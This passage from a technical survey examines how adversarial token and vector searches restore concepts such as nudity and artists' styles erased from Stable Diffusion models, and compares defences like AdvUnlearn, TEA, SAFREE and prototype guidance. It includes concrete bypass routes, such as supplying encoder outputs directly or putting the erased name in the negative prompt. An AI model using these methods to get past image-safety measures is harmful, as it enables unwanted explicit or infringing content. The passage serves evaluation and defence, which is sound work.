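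The two searches gave very different results for the tench. Against AdvUnlearn, the token search succeeded in 2 per cent of pictures and the vector search in 95 per cent. The results for Van Gogh are less consistent. Token search did slightly better than vector search against ESD, AGE and STEREO, and clearly better on the unedited model. One new token vector is apparently not a very good way to make Stable Diffusion produce a Van Gogh, even with the unedited model.

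Scores for the same removal method and concept can differ greatly between papers. For ESD and Van Gogh, the vector search scored 99.8 per cent in Beerens and colleagues' experiments and 13.2 per cent here. Beerens and colleagues adjusted all 59,136 numbers in the encoder output, while textual inversion adjusts 768. The classifiers also differed, and the papers may have used different copies of the edited model.

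ReCARE is Kim and colleagues' own method. Like STEREO, it uses textual inversion during training, which is similar to the vector test. It also tries to protect harmless things that usually appear with the concept. When Kim and colleagues erased nudity and then asked for a person, CLIP ranked "person" first among 81 labels for 94 per cent of ReCARE's pictures and 11 per cent of STEREO's. If independent tests confirm this, strong resistance to vector search doesn't have to come with the damage that Lu and colleagues observed.

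### Working vectors near random starting points

To learn where the successful encoder outputs lie, Beerens and colleagues also started some searches near the output for "a painting in the style of van Gogh" and others at outputs for random characters. In every region they sampled, the search found a vector close to its starting point that made the ESD model generate an image in Van Gogh's style. Searches that started near the erased phrase moved away from it. RECORD's prompts took much larger jumps and also stayed far from the phrase.

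Trabucco and colleagues found the same pattern in an unedited model, where a vector close to "strawberry" could produce a sombrero. Beerens and colleagues also saw hardly any difference between the ESD model and the unedited one, except that vectors moved away from the phrase less in the unedited model. Nearby solutions therefore seem to be a general property of these models rather than a result of erasure.

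If successful vectors were all close to the concept's name, a developer could repair the model by blocking the region around that name. If they lie near many different prompts, blocking all those regions would also block ordinary prompts. However, a sample of starting points can't show that a working vector lies near every possible prompt. Closeness is also measured in the encoder's output space, where a vector needn't correspond to any prompt.

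### When only the text encoder changed

AdvUnlearn needs separate treatment because it edits the text encoder and leaves the U-Net as it was. Write $T$ for the original encoder and $T'$ for the edited one. The original encoder output for the concept's name,

$$c=T(\text{name}),$$

still makes the U-Net draw the concept, because nothing in the U-Net has changed. A search over encoder outputs starts after the encoder, so $T'$ plays no part in it. Such a search has a guaranteed solution, and finding it says nothing about how well $T'$ works.

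The 92.0 per cent for AdvUnlearn and Van Gogh in the table above is a result of this kind. It doesn't count as a failure of the erasure, which was only meant to stop the edited encoder from producing such an output from text. RECORD's 33.0 per cent does count as a failure, because its prompts pass through $T'$. A learned token vector also passes through the encoder, so the 95 per cent for tench is relevant too if Kim and colleagues ran the search with the edited encoder in place. However, that vector may be one that no typed text would look up.

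The case is also a rare check on the search itself. Beerens and colleagues note that the success rate was not always higher than for edited U-Nets, although a solution must exist. For parachutes it was only 44.8 or 46.6 per cent, depending on the loss. Part of that shortfall may come from the classifier or from how reliably the U-Net draws parachutes. In the remaining cases the search missed a vector that exists, so a failed vector search on another model should not be taken as proof of erasure.

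### Did the model keep the concept, or did the vector supply it?

A vector search might succeed on an edited U-Net because the model retained the concept, which is the usual conclusion, or because the search put the information into the vector. The second explanation is conceivable because an encoder output has 59,136 numbers, while the latent of a finished picture has only 16,384. A 75-token prompt can carry far less information, about 1,200 bits, so a successful prompt is better evidence that the picture came from the model's weights.

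The results of Lu and colleagues count against the idea that one learned token vector can carry a whole concept into any model. If it could, textual inversion should have worked on the gradient-ascent model, but it succeeded in 0.6 per cent of pictures. But that model was also damaged in other ways. A cleaner control would be a model trained from the start without the concept and otherwise intact. If vector search made that model draw a tench too, success on an edited model would show little about what the edit had left behind.

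Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, raise the same difficulty about their own test. They identified directions in the U-Net's internal activations that respond to a concept in the original model, and added them to the edited model while it was generating. The prompt and the weights stayed the same, and one set of directions served all test prompts and seeds. With ESD-x, this brought back cats in 74 per cent of pictures, while random directions of matched size brought back none. For Van Gogh the figure was 12 per cent, and for most styles and copyrighted characters it was low. (Each figure is the better of two variants, chosen after seeing the test results, so it is somewhat optimistic.)

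The directions come from the original model, so Shi and colleagues accept that the edited model may have built the concept from information they supplied. They claim only that the edited model still responds to it. The low score for Van Gogh doesn't show that the style is gone, because an optimised encoder output restored the style in nearly every picture from an ESD model.

Beerens and colleagues compared activations near the narrowest part of the U-Net. When one of their prompts restored Van Gogh's style in an edited model, the activations were about as far from the original model's as those for a photograph of a sports car. The artist's name alone gave activations much closer to the original model's but did not restore the style. They infer that erasure changes how the U-Net responds to text and leaves the information about the style in place. The measurement shows that the edited model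 produces the restored pictures differently from the original model, but it can't show how much of the information came from the prompt.

Another test is to fine-tune the model after erasure. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) ask whether erasure removes an ability or only suppresses it for particular prompts. Shi and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that light fine-tuning can restore an erased concept. Fine-tuning also supplies information, so this test needs the same control.

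### A new seed

A removed concept can also return without any search. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) took 200 prompts from a benchmark for nudity and generated one picture per prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed. They set aside the prompts that had failed and ran the rest with 20 new seeds each, changing nothing else.

| Method | Pictures with nudity, fixed seed | Pictures with nudity, 20 seeds | Return on new seeds, for prompts that had passed |
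|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 169 of 200 | 3,408 of 4,000 | 70% |
| FMN | 152 | 3,245 | 55% |
| UCE | 71 | 1,339 | 25% |
| MACE | 61 | 1,235 | 22% |
| ESD | 28 | 510 | 7% |
| SalUn | 4 | 88 | 1% |

(FMN and MACE are two more erasure methods that act on cross-attention.)

Average failure rates fell slightly with the new seeds. UCE failed in 35.5 per cent of pictures with the fixed seed and 33.5 per cent with 20 seeds, while ESD's rate fell from 14.0 to 12.75 per cent. One seed per prompt is therefore enough for a fair estimate of a model's overall failure rate, but not of the rate for any one prompt. By these figures, UCE prompts that failed with the fixed seed failed only about half the time with the new seeds, and those that passed failed a quarter of the time.

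Small failure rates add up when a user can generate more pictures from the same prompt. If every passing prompt had a 7 per cent chance of failure per picture, as the average for ESD suggests, the chance of at least one failure in 20 pictures would be $1-0.93^{20}\approx 77$ per cent. The true share of passing prompts that fail at least once in 20 pictures is probably lower, because failures will cluster on certain prompts.

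Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which draws its noise at random, so most steps use starting points where the concept wouldn't appear anyway. When they concentrated ESD's training on the seeds that still produced nudity, the rate at which nudity returned fell from 7 to 2 per cent.

A search that tries many prompts also generates many pictures, so some of its successes may be due to lucky seeds. In the noise experiments of Lu and colleagues, ordinary samplers that add random noise during generation brought erased concepts back in 13 to 21 per cent of pictures for three erasure methods. With stronger noise, and with CLIP picking the best of 24 pictures for each prompt, the rate was 22 to 31 per cent. A fair baseline for any search is the concept's plain name, run with as many seeds as the search had attempts.

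### Errors of the classifier

All these percentages depend on a program that decides whether a picture contains the concept. If it recognises a share $s$ of the pictures that do and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of those that don't, a true rate $p$ appears as

$$r=p\,s+(1-p)\,f.$$

If $s=0.90$ and $f=0.03$, a reported rate of 3.4 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 0.5 per cent, and a reported 64 per cent to about 70 per cent. Errors of this size are too small to explain the difference between the plain name and RECORD, but they could easily account for a difference between two methods that score 1 and 4 per cent.

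The error rates may also differ between pictures made from the plain name and those made from an optimised input, because a search can find pictures that a classifier labels as the concept even though they don't show it properly. Shi and colleagues found outputs with the texture or a part of the concept but not the whole thing in its scene. Beerens and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as their classifier, which chooses the label that best helps it predict the noise added to a picture. Their search also minimises a noise-prediction error, in a closely related model, so the search and the classifier might share mistakes. For nudity, the classifier chose among only four labels and an empty one, compared with about 50 for objects and styles.

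Komaei Koma and colleagues took more precautions, training with one nudity classifier and evaluating with another. People also checked 2,000 pictures per method, and their results were close to the automatic ones.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' token-search rates for nudity are all multiples of 1/81, which suggests 81 pictures per model. ESD's 3.70 per cent would then be three pictures, and MACE's 2.47 per cent would be two.

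### Unequal searches

Lu and colleagues gave textual inversion, the vector search, 100 pictures of the concept and 3,000 steps. Their token search ran for 40 steps and covered 30 prompts per concept instead of 100, because it took so much computation. Some of the gap between 71.2 and 26.8 per cent for UCE may come from how much less searching the token method did.

Based on the settings that Beerens and colleagues report, each token search evaluated the edited model on the order of 160,000 times, and each vector search about 5,000 times. The vector search still restored the concept more often in most cases, so a lack of computation can't explain why the token search did worse. However, each evaluation is less useful to a token search, which uses most of them on replacements that it rejects.

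The permitted prompt length also affects the results. RECORD restored Van Gogh in 26.2 per cent of the ESD model's pictures with 16 tokens, 40.0 per cent with 32 and 64.0 per cent with 64. Longer prompts didn't always help. For garbage trucks and the AdvUnlearn model, the rate fell from 63.8 per cent with 16 tokens to 50.0 per cent with 64. The search over 64 positions could also have found the shorter prompts, so its lower score reflects the difficulty of searching the larger space.

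## Defences that act on the text embedding

Developers can also use vector and token search to protect a model. Some defences run a search during training and teach the model to resist the inputs it finds. Others leave the weights unchanged and check or correct the embedding for each prompt. Most of these defences also alter the pictures generated from ordinary prompts, so evaluating them requires measuring that damage as well as the attack success rate.

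### Training against harmful vectors

AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training, an idea that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, took from image classifiers. A classifier becomes harder to fool if its training includes examples designed to fool it. AdvUnlearn alternates between two steps. The inner step puts a free token vector $v$ in front of the concept's name and looks for the value that best brings the concept back:

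$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(v))-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta^*$ for the original ones, $c$ is the encoder output for the name, and $c(v)$ is the output for the name with $v$ in front. The outer step then changes the weights so that this input stops working:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c(v^*))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,r)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

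$L_{\text{ESD}}$ is ESD's training loss, applied to the input that the inner step found. The second part keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones for 243 harmless prompts $r$, each of the form "a photo of" some object.

The inner step uses vectors because their gradients take little compute to calculate. Each of the 1,000 outer steps follows 30 gradient steps on $v$, for 30,000 in total. Each token search by Beerens and colleagues took about 160,000 model evaluations, so running one before every outer step would take about 160 million.

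Zhang and colleagues first tried the method without the harmless prompts, and it damaged ordinary pictures. The table gives the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, the token search from the previous section, on models with nudity erased. The FID is calculated on pictures generated from 10,000 MS-COCO captions.

| Version | Part trained | Token search succeeds | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 100% | 16.7 |
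| ESD | U-Net | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD with the inner step | U-Net | 43% | 26.5 |
| The same, with harmless prompts | U-Net | 65% | 19.9 |
| The same, with harmless prompts | text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |
| ESD | text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |

Training the U-Net with the harmless prompts restored image quality but lost most of the protection. Training the text encoder instead gave much better protection at about the same FID. Plain ESD on the text encoder has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but its FID of 59.1 means the model also draws ordinary things badly.

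Adversarial training is slow even when it searches continuous vectors instead of words. Using one inner step instead of 30 cut the time per outer step from 79 to 12 seconds and raised the success rate from 21 to 29 per cent.

### Does training on vectors protect against tokens?

The relaxation bound implies that a model that resists every possible vector at some position also resists every token there. It doesn't guarantee that a model trained with AdvUnlearn resists token searches, because the inner step finds a bad vector near its random starting point rather than the worst one. AdvUnlearn also trains against a single added vector, while a token search usually adds several tokens.

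AdvUnlearn resisted token search better than vector search. Across six erased concepts, the token search UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2 to 21 per cent of cases, and two others, PEZ and the method of Mahajan and colleagues, succeeded in at most 6 per cent. CCE, the form of textual inversion used in the previous section's tests, searches vectors and succeeded in 24 to 48 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger space that a vector search can use.

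In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of attack on four adversarially trained models with nudity erased. S-GRACE is their method, and R.A.C.E. is an earlier one.

| Method | Inner step during training | Token search | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.A.C.E. | gradient steps on one noise sample | 47% | 71% |
| AdvUnlearn | gradient steps, new noise each time | 21% | 58% |
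| S-GRACE | one noise sample plus CLIP similarity | 13% | 60% |
| STEREO | textual inversion | 31% | 6% |

STEREO is the only one of the four that resists vector search, and its inner step is the same kind of search as the test. Against tokens it does worse than AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE. So a method's protection seems to depend a good deal on how closely its training resembles the attack, and a low rate against one kind of search doesn't predict a low rate against the other. (Zhang and colleagues measured 39 per cent for CCE on AdvUnlearn and nudity, so the exact rates also depend on the set-up.)

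### A cheaper inner step

Yin and colleagues argue that a method like AdvUnlearn is slow because the inner loss is noisy. The loss is an average over random noise and time steps, which a few samples approximate poorly. They tested this on partly erased models by generating images from the vectors that inner searches had found with different numbers of samples. The average CLIPScore for the concept was 26.2 with 100 samples, 25.0 with ten and 23.8 with one.

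S-GRACE uses only one sample and compensates by adding a second objective, which rewards similarity between the text encoder's outputs for the harmful vector and for the concept's name. This raised the CLIPScore from 23.8 to 24.7. The resulting vectors are better than those from one sample alone, but no better than those from the ten samples AdvUnlearn uses. S-GRACE's advantage against token search must therefore come at least partly from its outer step.

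That outer step involves only the text encoder. Write $t$ for the original encoder's output for the concept, $a$ for its output for the harmful vector, and $u$ for the new output that the encoder should learn for that vector, all scaled to length one. The loss includes

$$(1+u\cdot t)+\alpha\,(1-u\cdot a).$$

The first part of the loss pushes $u$ away from the concept. The second keeps $u$ near its old value, so that its new meaning is related rather than arbitrary. If $u$ could point in any direction, the loss would be lowest when $u$ points along $\alpha a-t$.

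Oddly, with $\alpha=1.2$, the value in the paper, the encoder learns very little from a harmful vector that matches the concept too well. If $a$ and $t$ have a cosine similarity of 0.90, the best $u$ has a similarity of only 0.15 to the concept. If their similarity is 0.99, the best $u$ keeps a similarity of 0.74. If they are identical, the best $u$ is the old output, so the encoder does not need to change.

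This could explain a result in the paper. The success rate of token search was 74 per cent without the CLIP objective, 13 per cent with a weight of 0.1 and 37 per cent with a weight of 0.5. Yin and colleagues put the last figure down to lower-quality vectors. The calculation suggests that some of them may simply have been too close to the concept. (It ignores another part of the loss, which holds the outputs for 16 related prompts in place.)

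S-GRACE takes about 4 minutes, compared with 1,170 minutes for AdvUnlearn on the same task, because its outer step doesn't involve the U-Net. The two methods damage ordinary pictures about equally, with a CLIPScore of 29.4 for S-GRACE and 29.3 for AdvUnlearn, compared with 31.3 for the unedited model.

The defence works poorly on broader concepts. Token search still succeeded in 38 per cent of cases for violence and 73 per cent for illegal activity. Images generated from the harmful vectors for these concepts mostly didn't show violence or illegal activity, so the encoder had been training against the wrong inputs.

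### Making harmful and harmless prompts look alike

Text encoder alignment (*TEA*; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the text encoder without searching for harmful vectors. A language model wrote 50 prompts containing nudity and five harmless counterparts for each, such as the same garden scene with a woman in a summer dress. A small network, the discriminator, is trained to classify single rows of the encoder output by the kind of prompt they came from. The text encoder is trained to make the discriminator misclassify rows, while a second loss keeps the rows for the harmless prompts close to their original values. The U-Net doesn't change.

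A bound motivates this design. Let $R_{\text{concept}}$ be the probability that a prompt of the harmful kind leads to a picture with the concept, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the same probability for the harmless kind. Then

$$R_{\text{concept}}\le R_{\text{safe}}+\tfrac12 d,$$

where $d$ is twice the largest difference in how often any classifier from a suitable family flags the two kinds of encoder output. If the best classifier flags 30 per cent of the outputs for harmful prompts and 10 per cent of the others, $d$ is 0.4, and the harmful prompts can produce the concept at most 20 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. If no classifier can tell them apart, the U-Net can't either.

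However, the bound applies only to prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can choose a prompt that this distribution almost never produces. The bound also requires the whole encoder outputs to be indistinguishable, but TEA's discriminator receives one row at a time and never receives the padding rows. Those rows strongly affect the picture in version 1.x. They presumably change along with the end-of-text row, which they closely resemble, but the loss doesn't require them to.

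Farashah and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three existing collections of adversarial prompts for nudity.

| Method | Attacks that succeed | CLIPScore | Training time | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.6% | 31.5 | – | 1 |
| SAFREE | 55.6% | 31.2 | none | about 1.5 |
| ESD | 32.6% | 30.6 | 0.7 hours | 1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 29.2 | 15 hours | 1 |
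| TEA | 1.1% | 30.7 | 5 seconds | 1 |

TEA protects about as well as AdvUnlearn here, with better pictures and far less training. The adversarial prompts existed beforehand, so this is an easier test than a search against the finished model. In three such searches, attacks also succeeded least often against TEA. But when Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities and ran UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack succeeded in two of 50 pictures for TEA and three of 50 for AdvUnlearn.

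All these attacks search for prompts. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE resist prompts well but learned vectors poorly, so a test with textual inversion would be more informative than another prompt attack. The paper also leaves out attackers who fine-tune the model.

One experiment confirms that a word's meaning spreads through the encoder output. When the discriminator was given only the positions of the offending words, the success rate on one of the three collections rose from 1.2 to 28.3 per cent, evidently because later positions had kept the information.

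Retrained text encoders are easy to reuse. Farashah and colleagues trained the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and copied two of them, without further training, into FLUX.1-dev, another developer's model that uses the same two encoders. The average success rate on FLUX.1-dev fell from 66 to 25 per cent. Some of the remaining successes were detector errors, since many of the flagged pictures showed clothed people. On the collection with the most remaining successes, the first detector flagged 48 per cent of the pictures and a second detector flagged 16 per cent.

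Reusing a text encoder works less well when the U-Net differs more. AdvUnlearn's encoder lowered the attack success rate from 96 to 16 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90 to 61 per cent in DreamShaper, a model that a user adapted from Stable Diffusion. With S-GRACE's encoder, the rate in DreamShaper was 44 per cent.

### Projecting the embedding away from a concept

A defence can also leave all the weights alone and edit the encoder output before it reaches the U-Net. *SAFREE* (2024) describes a method of this kind. It masks the tokens of a prompt to find out which of them bring it close to a "toxic" subspace, the set of directions that harmful concepts span. It then projects the vectors of these trigger tokens onto the directions at right angles to that subspace. If the columns of a matrix $C$ span the harmful subspace, the standard formula for such a projection is

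$$x'=\left(I-C(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}\right)x.$$

In two dimensions, suppose the harmful direction is $(1,0)$ and a trigger token has the vector $(3,4)$. Projecting out the harmful direction gives $(0,4)$, which has no harmful component. This also shortens the vector from length 5 to length 4. Because the encoder's real outputs lie on a thin shell, the result may be unlike anything the U-Net saw in training.

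SAFREE therefore also keeps the vector within the space of the user's input. If it does this with a second projection, that projection can bring back some of what the first removed. For example, if the input space is the line through $(3,4)$, the closest point on it to $(0,4)$ is $(1.92,\,2.56)$. Its harmful component is 1.92, nearly two thirds of the original 3. The effect should be smaller for a real prompt, which spans many more directions, but removing the harmful component still conflicts with staying in the input space.

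Projecting only the rows at the trigger words would also leave the padding rows of version 1.x unchanged, and these rows carry the prompt's meaning too.

The published results for SAFREE vary a lot. Farashah and colleagues report that Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, succeeded against it in 77 per cent of cases, while Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, report 22 per cent. The tests clearly differed, since the attack's success rate against the unedited model was 98 per cent in the first paper and 71 per cent in the second, but SAFREE removed a far larger share of the successes in the second. Reported speeds also differ. Farashah and colleagues found that SAFREE made generation about 50 per cent slower, while Cai and colleagues found it among the fastest methods, at one second per picture.

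*InGuard* (2026) describes a more selective projection. A small classifier uses the prompt's embedding to predict which kinds of risk are present, and that prediction determines the harmful subspace. The method then measures how much each token contributes by replacing it and encoding the prompt again. A gate blends the original vector with the projected one according to that contribution. At the gate's midpoint, the vector $(3,4)$ from the example would become $(1.5,\,4)$. Borderline words therefore lose only part of their meaning, but the text encoder has to run once more for each token the method tests.

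A classifier can also block the prompt. Latent Guard, a 2024 method by Runtao Liu and colleagues, compares a prompt with a list of forbidden concepts in a space learned on top of the text encoder, and blocks the prompt if it is too close to one of them. This leaves accepted prompts unchanged, but a user whose prompt is wrongly blocked gets no picture. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful prompts but also flags 2 per cent of harmless ones, about 95 per cent of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

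### Learned vectors as negative prompts

Broad concepts such as violence cover many different scenes, which makes them difficult for most of these methods. Cai and colleagues represent each concept with several learned vectors, which they call prototypes.

1. They write 400 prompts with the concept and 400 counterparts that keep everything else, and generate four pictures from each.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the pictures into vectors. Subtracting the vectors for each counterpart from those for its prompt gives the directions in which the concept changes a picture.
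3. A clustering algorithm sorts these differences into 16 groups and takes the average of each.
4. For each average, gradient descent looks for a short sequence of free token vectors whose pooled embedding points the same way. This sequence is the prototype.

At generation time, the program picks the prototype $p$ closest to the user's prompt and adds a negative term to the guidance formula:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr)-\beta\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

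It leaves out the last term if no prototype is similar enough. In the earlier guidance example, the prediction was 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.50 after guidance. If the prototype's prediction is 0.23 and $\beta$ is 5, the result falls to 0.35.

On I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 user prompts, a detector flagged 35.6 per cent of the unedited model's pictures, 8.8 per cent of those made with SAFREE and 5.2 per cent of those made with prototypes. Adversarial prompts from three attacks succeeded 7 to 15 per cent of the time against prototypes, compared with 22 to 38 per cent against SAFREE. However, prototypes changed the pictures more than SAFREE did, with an FID of 45.1 compared with 36.3.

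Cai and colleagues put the preparation time at 5.7 seconds, but this can't include generating the pictures. Step 1 needs 3,200 of them per concept, which would take almost an hour at the paper's speed of one second each. Each denoising step with a prototype also needs a third noise prediction, so it is surprising that the paper claims generation doesn't slow down.

The prototypes are unusually readable for learned vectors. Cai and colleagues ran every token in CLIP's vocabulary through the text encoder and listed those closest to each prototype. For illegal activity, these include "smuggling", "hostage" and "graffiti". One reason the prototypes are readable may be that this comparison uses the same pooled embedding that the search optimised, while Trabucco and colleagues measured the distance to words before encoding.

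The lists also point to a possible problem with harmless prompts. One prototype for violence is closest to "bartender" and "waitress", and one for shocking content is closest to "nigerians" and "blackhistorymonth". A harmless prompt on one of these subjects could select that prototype, and the model would then steer away from what the user asked for. Average scores on ordinary captions hardly test this. A simple check would be to generate pictures from harmless prompts that use each prototype's closest words.

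### A safety vector or a safer prompt

Defences can also use either vectors or words. PromptGuard learns a safety vector and adds it to the user's prompt, where it acts as a hidden instruction. A 2024 prompt optimiser by Zongyu Wu and colleagues uses a language model to rewrite the prompt into a safer one before it reaches the text encoder.

A rewriter can delete harmful words from the prompt, while a safety vector leaves them in place and has to override them. The relaxation bound would favour the vector if both methods only added to the prompt, but it does not cover deletion. Because of the causal mask, a vector placed at the start of the prompt can influence every word, but one placed at the end can influence only the end-of-text row and the padding.

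The user or a reviewer can read a rewritten prompt, see what has changed, and object if it no longer matches the original intent. A rewritten prompt also works in any image model that accepts text, while a safety vector, like other learned vectors, may fail in a different model. But rewriting requires running a language model for every request and may alter harmless prompts, whereas a safety vector adds almost no computation.

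The closest measured comparison between words and learned vectors involves negative prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers away from a written description of unwanted content, while prototype guidance uses learned vectors. In tests by Cai and colleagues, adversarial prompts succeeded 46 to 69 per cent of the time against SLD and 7 to 15 per cent against prototype guidance. But SLD uses one description for everything, while prototype guidance chooses among many vectors, so the gap doesn't show how much comes from using vectors instead of words. A test of SLD that chose among 16 written negative prompts in the same way would show this.

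### Which inputs each defence covers

A defence can only affect inputs that pass through it.

| Defence | Typed prompt | Learned token vectors | Encoder output supplied directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | covered | nothing to rewrite | nothing to rewrite |
| Retrained text encoder | covered | covered, but weak in tests | not covered |
| Projection, prototypes or a classifier on the embedding | covered | covered if the program runs the check | covered only if the program checks supplied matrices |
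| Retrained U-Net | covered | covered, with very mixed results | covered, with very mixed results |

Retraining the encoder with S-GRACE or TEA, as with AdvUnlearn in the previous section, does not protect against someone who bypasses the encoder and supplies a text embedding directly. Checks at generation time depend on the software around the model, so anyone who controls that software can remove them.

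Free vectors can also evade a check on the pooled embedding alone, because they can give a prompt a harmless pooled embedding while the other 76 rows contain something else. A check should therefore cover the whole embedding matrix.

A retrained U-Net processes every input, whatever its source. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, STEREO has the best result for nudity against vector search, a rate of 6 per cent, but that search adjusted only one token vector. Optimising the whole encoder output would be a harder test.

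## What released systems let a user search

An optimised vector is useful only to someone who can feed it into the model, which depends on how the developer releases the model. Some services accept only text, others also load files of learned token vectors, and open weights let the user supply any vector.

### Text, embedding files and open weights

| Access | What the user can supply | Gradients of the deployed model |
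|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | a prompt, and often a picture to edit | no |
| Service that loads embedding files | the same, plus token vectors | only if the weights are also public |
| Open weights | token vectors, encoder outputs or new weights | yes |

OpenAI's image service accepts prompts only as text, up to 32,000 characters according to its documentation. At about four characters per token, that is roughly a hundred times as much text as Stable Diffusion 1.x accepts. The service returns images but no gradients, so a user has to either try prompts and look at the results, or find prompts on an open model and hope they transfer, as PEZ's prompts did to Midjourney. OpenAI can also withdraw a model, as it did with DALL-E 2 on May 12, 2026 and gpt-image-1 on October 23, and a prompt that worked on either may fail on its successor.

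Many of these "text-only" services also edit pictures, so the name is slightly misleading. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes changing part or all of an existing image with a new prompt. A user can change the pixels of an uploaded picture in very small steps, so a nearly continuous search is possible in principle, using gradients from an open model. For such a service, a search for token vectors is less relevant than the tests in which Lu and colleagues had an edited model fill in or finish a picture.

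Runware's *Embeddings* page describes a hosted service of the second kind, where a learned embedding can steer the picture towards a concept or away from it. One of fal's interfaces goes further and lets the user give web addresses for the base model and a custom U-Net. Erasing a concept from the default U-Net would achieve little there, because the user could supply an unedited one.

A service that lets users load a vector doesn't necessarily let them search for one. The vector searches on erased models computed gradients through the edited model, which requires access to its weights. If a service loads embeddings but keeps its edited weights private, the user has to train the vector on a different model, and learned vectors often transfer poorly.

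With open weights, the user can run every search described so far. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running these models, accepts an encoder output in place of a prompt.

Tests of erasure rarely consider the negative prompt, although many programs let the user set it. Hugging Face's *Textual Inversion* guide shows how to load EasyNegative, a popular learned embedding, and use it there to avoid unwanted features. In the earlier guidance example, an ESD model predicted 0.16 for the erased name and 0.20 for the empty prompt. If the user leaves the prompt empty and puts the name in the negative prompt, the guided prediction is

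$$0.16+7.5\times(0.20-0.16)=0.46,$$

close to the 0.50 that the unedited model gives for the name. The arithmetic suggests that a negative prompt could undo this kind of erasure without any search. Whether real ESD models behave this way is easy to check.

### Sharing learned vectors

Embedding files are tiny because a single vector for version 1.x has only 768 numbers, which take up 3 kilobytes at four bytes each. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the Diffusers library loads files in its own format and in that of Automatic1111, a widely used interface for Stable Diffusion. People can therefore exchange vectors between programs that use the same text encoder.

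Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion concepts library* lists 1,048 such uploads, including artists' styles and objects. The number of distinct concepts is probably lower, because some uploads have numbered names like "irit1", "irit2" and "irit3", which look like repeated attempts at one concept.

Many more textual inversion embeddings are on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Its programming interface has a separate category for them. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers all 87,042 models on the site up to December 15, 2023. About 5,000 of these, or 5.8 per cent, were embeddings, and 84.4 per cent were LoRAs and similar files, which contain a small trained change to the model's weights.

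Embeddings have since become a smaller share of adapters, which are add-on files that need a base model. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) counts over 225,000 adapters on Civitai, 97 per cent of them LoRAs, so at most about 6,800 can have been embeddings. That is 3 per cent or less, compared with about 6.4 per cent in the earlier data. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a similar total of 221,304 adapters in January 2025 but didn't report embeddings separately.

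People who want something that the base model doesn't draw well usually install new weights, some of which are harmful. Wagner and Cetinic classify about 15 per cent of adapters as deepfake adapters, designed to reproduce a particular person. But abuse often doesn't require weights made for it. Wei and colleagues found that 37 per cent of the explicit images on the site came from explicit prompts to models that weren't made for such content.

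### Which test is realistic?

Researchers disagree about what a successful vector search implies for a product's safety. The result applies directly to open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run the same search. The same person can also fine-tune the model or install a LoRA, which is a greater risk. If the unedited weights are already public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, users can run those instead of searching, so erasure can protect an open model only if the developer does it before the first release.

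For a text-only service, a vector search result is only indirect evidence of what customers can generate, because they have to type their prompts. The case for relying on token tests is strongest for the model from which SalUn had removed nudity. Vector search nearly always restored the concept in that model and token search rarely did, so a developer who looked only at the vector result would greatly overestimate the risk from typed prompts.

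Results on the ESD model with Van Gogh's style removed support the opposite view, because RECORD restored the style far more often than earlier token searches had. A developer who relied on the earlier searches would have released a model that was far easier to break than it seemed. The vector search's near-perfect success would have been a reason to keep looking for tokens that restored the style.

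Token tests also assume more access than many users have. RECORD evaluates the edited model many thousands of times and compares its noise predictions with the original model's. A customer of a closed service can't obtain those predictions and would have trouble generating that many pictures unnoticed. RECORD therefore measures how well typed prompts can work when someone with the developer's access searches for them. This is also a worst case, but it covers a narrower set of inputs than a search over continuous vectors.

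The developer of a text-only product should run both the vector test and the token test, because token search can succeed where vector search fails. Yin and colleagues found STEREO much weaker against token search than against vector search, probably because their vector search could adjust only one position. The developer should base claims about customers on the token result. A third test, with ordinary access and a realistic limit on the number of pictures, would show how much of the token test's worst case an outsider can reach.

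A check on the finished picture works however the user produced it. A hosted service can run the check on its own computers, where the user cannot disable it. The check will still miss some pictures. If it catches 95 per cent of pictures with the blocked concept and its misses are independent, a user who generates 20 such pictures has a $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64$ per cent chance that at least one passes. But the service has a record of the blocked attempts and can suspend the account long before the twentieth.

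### From CLIP to language models

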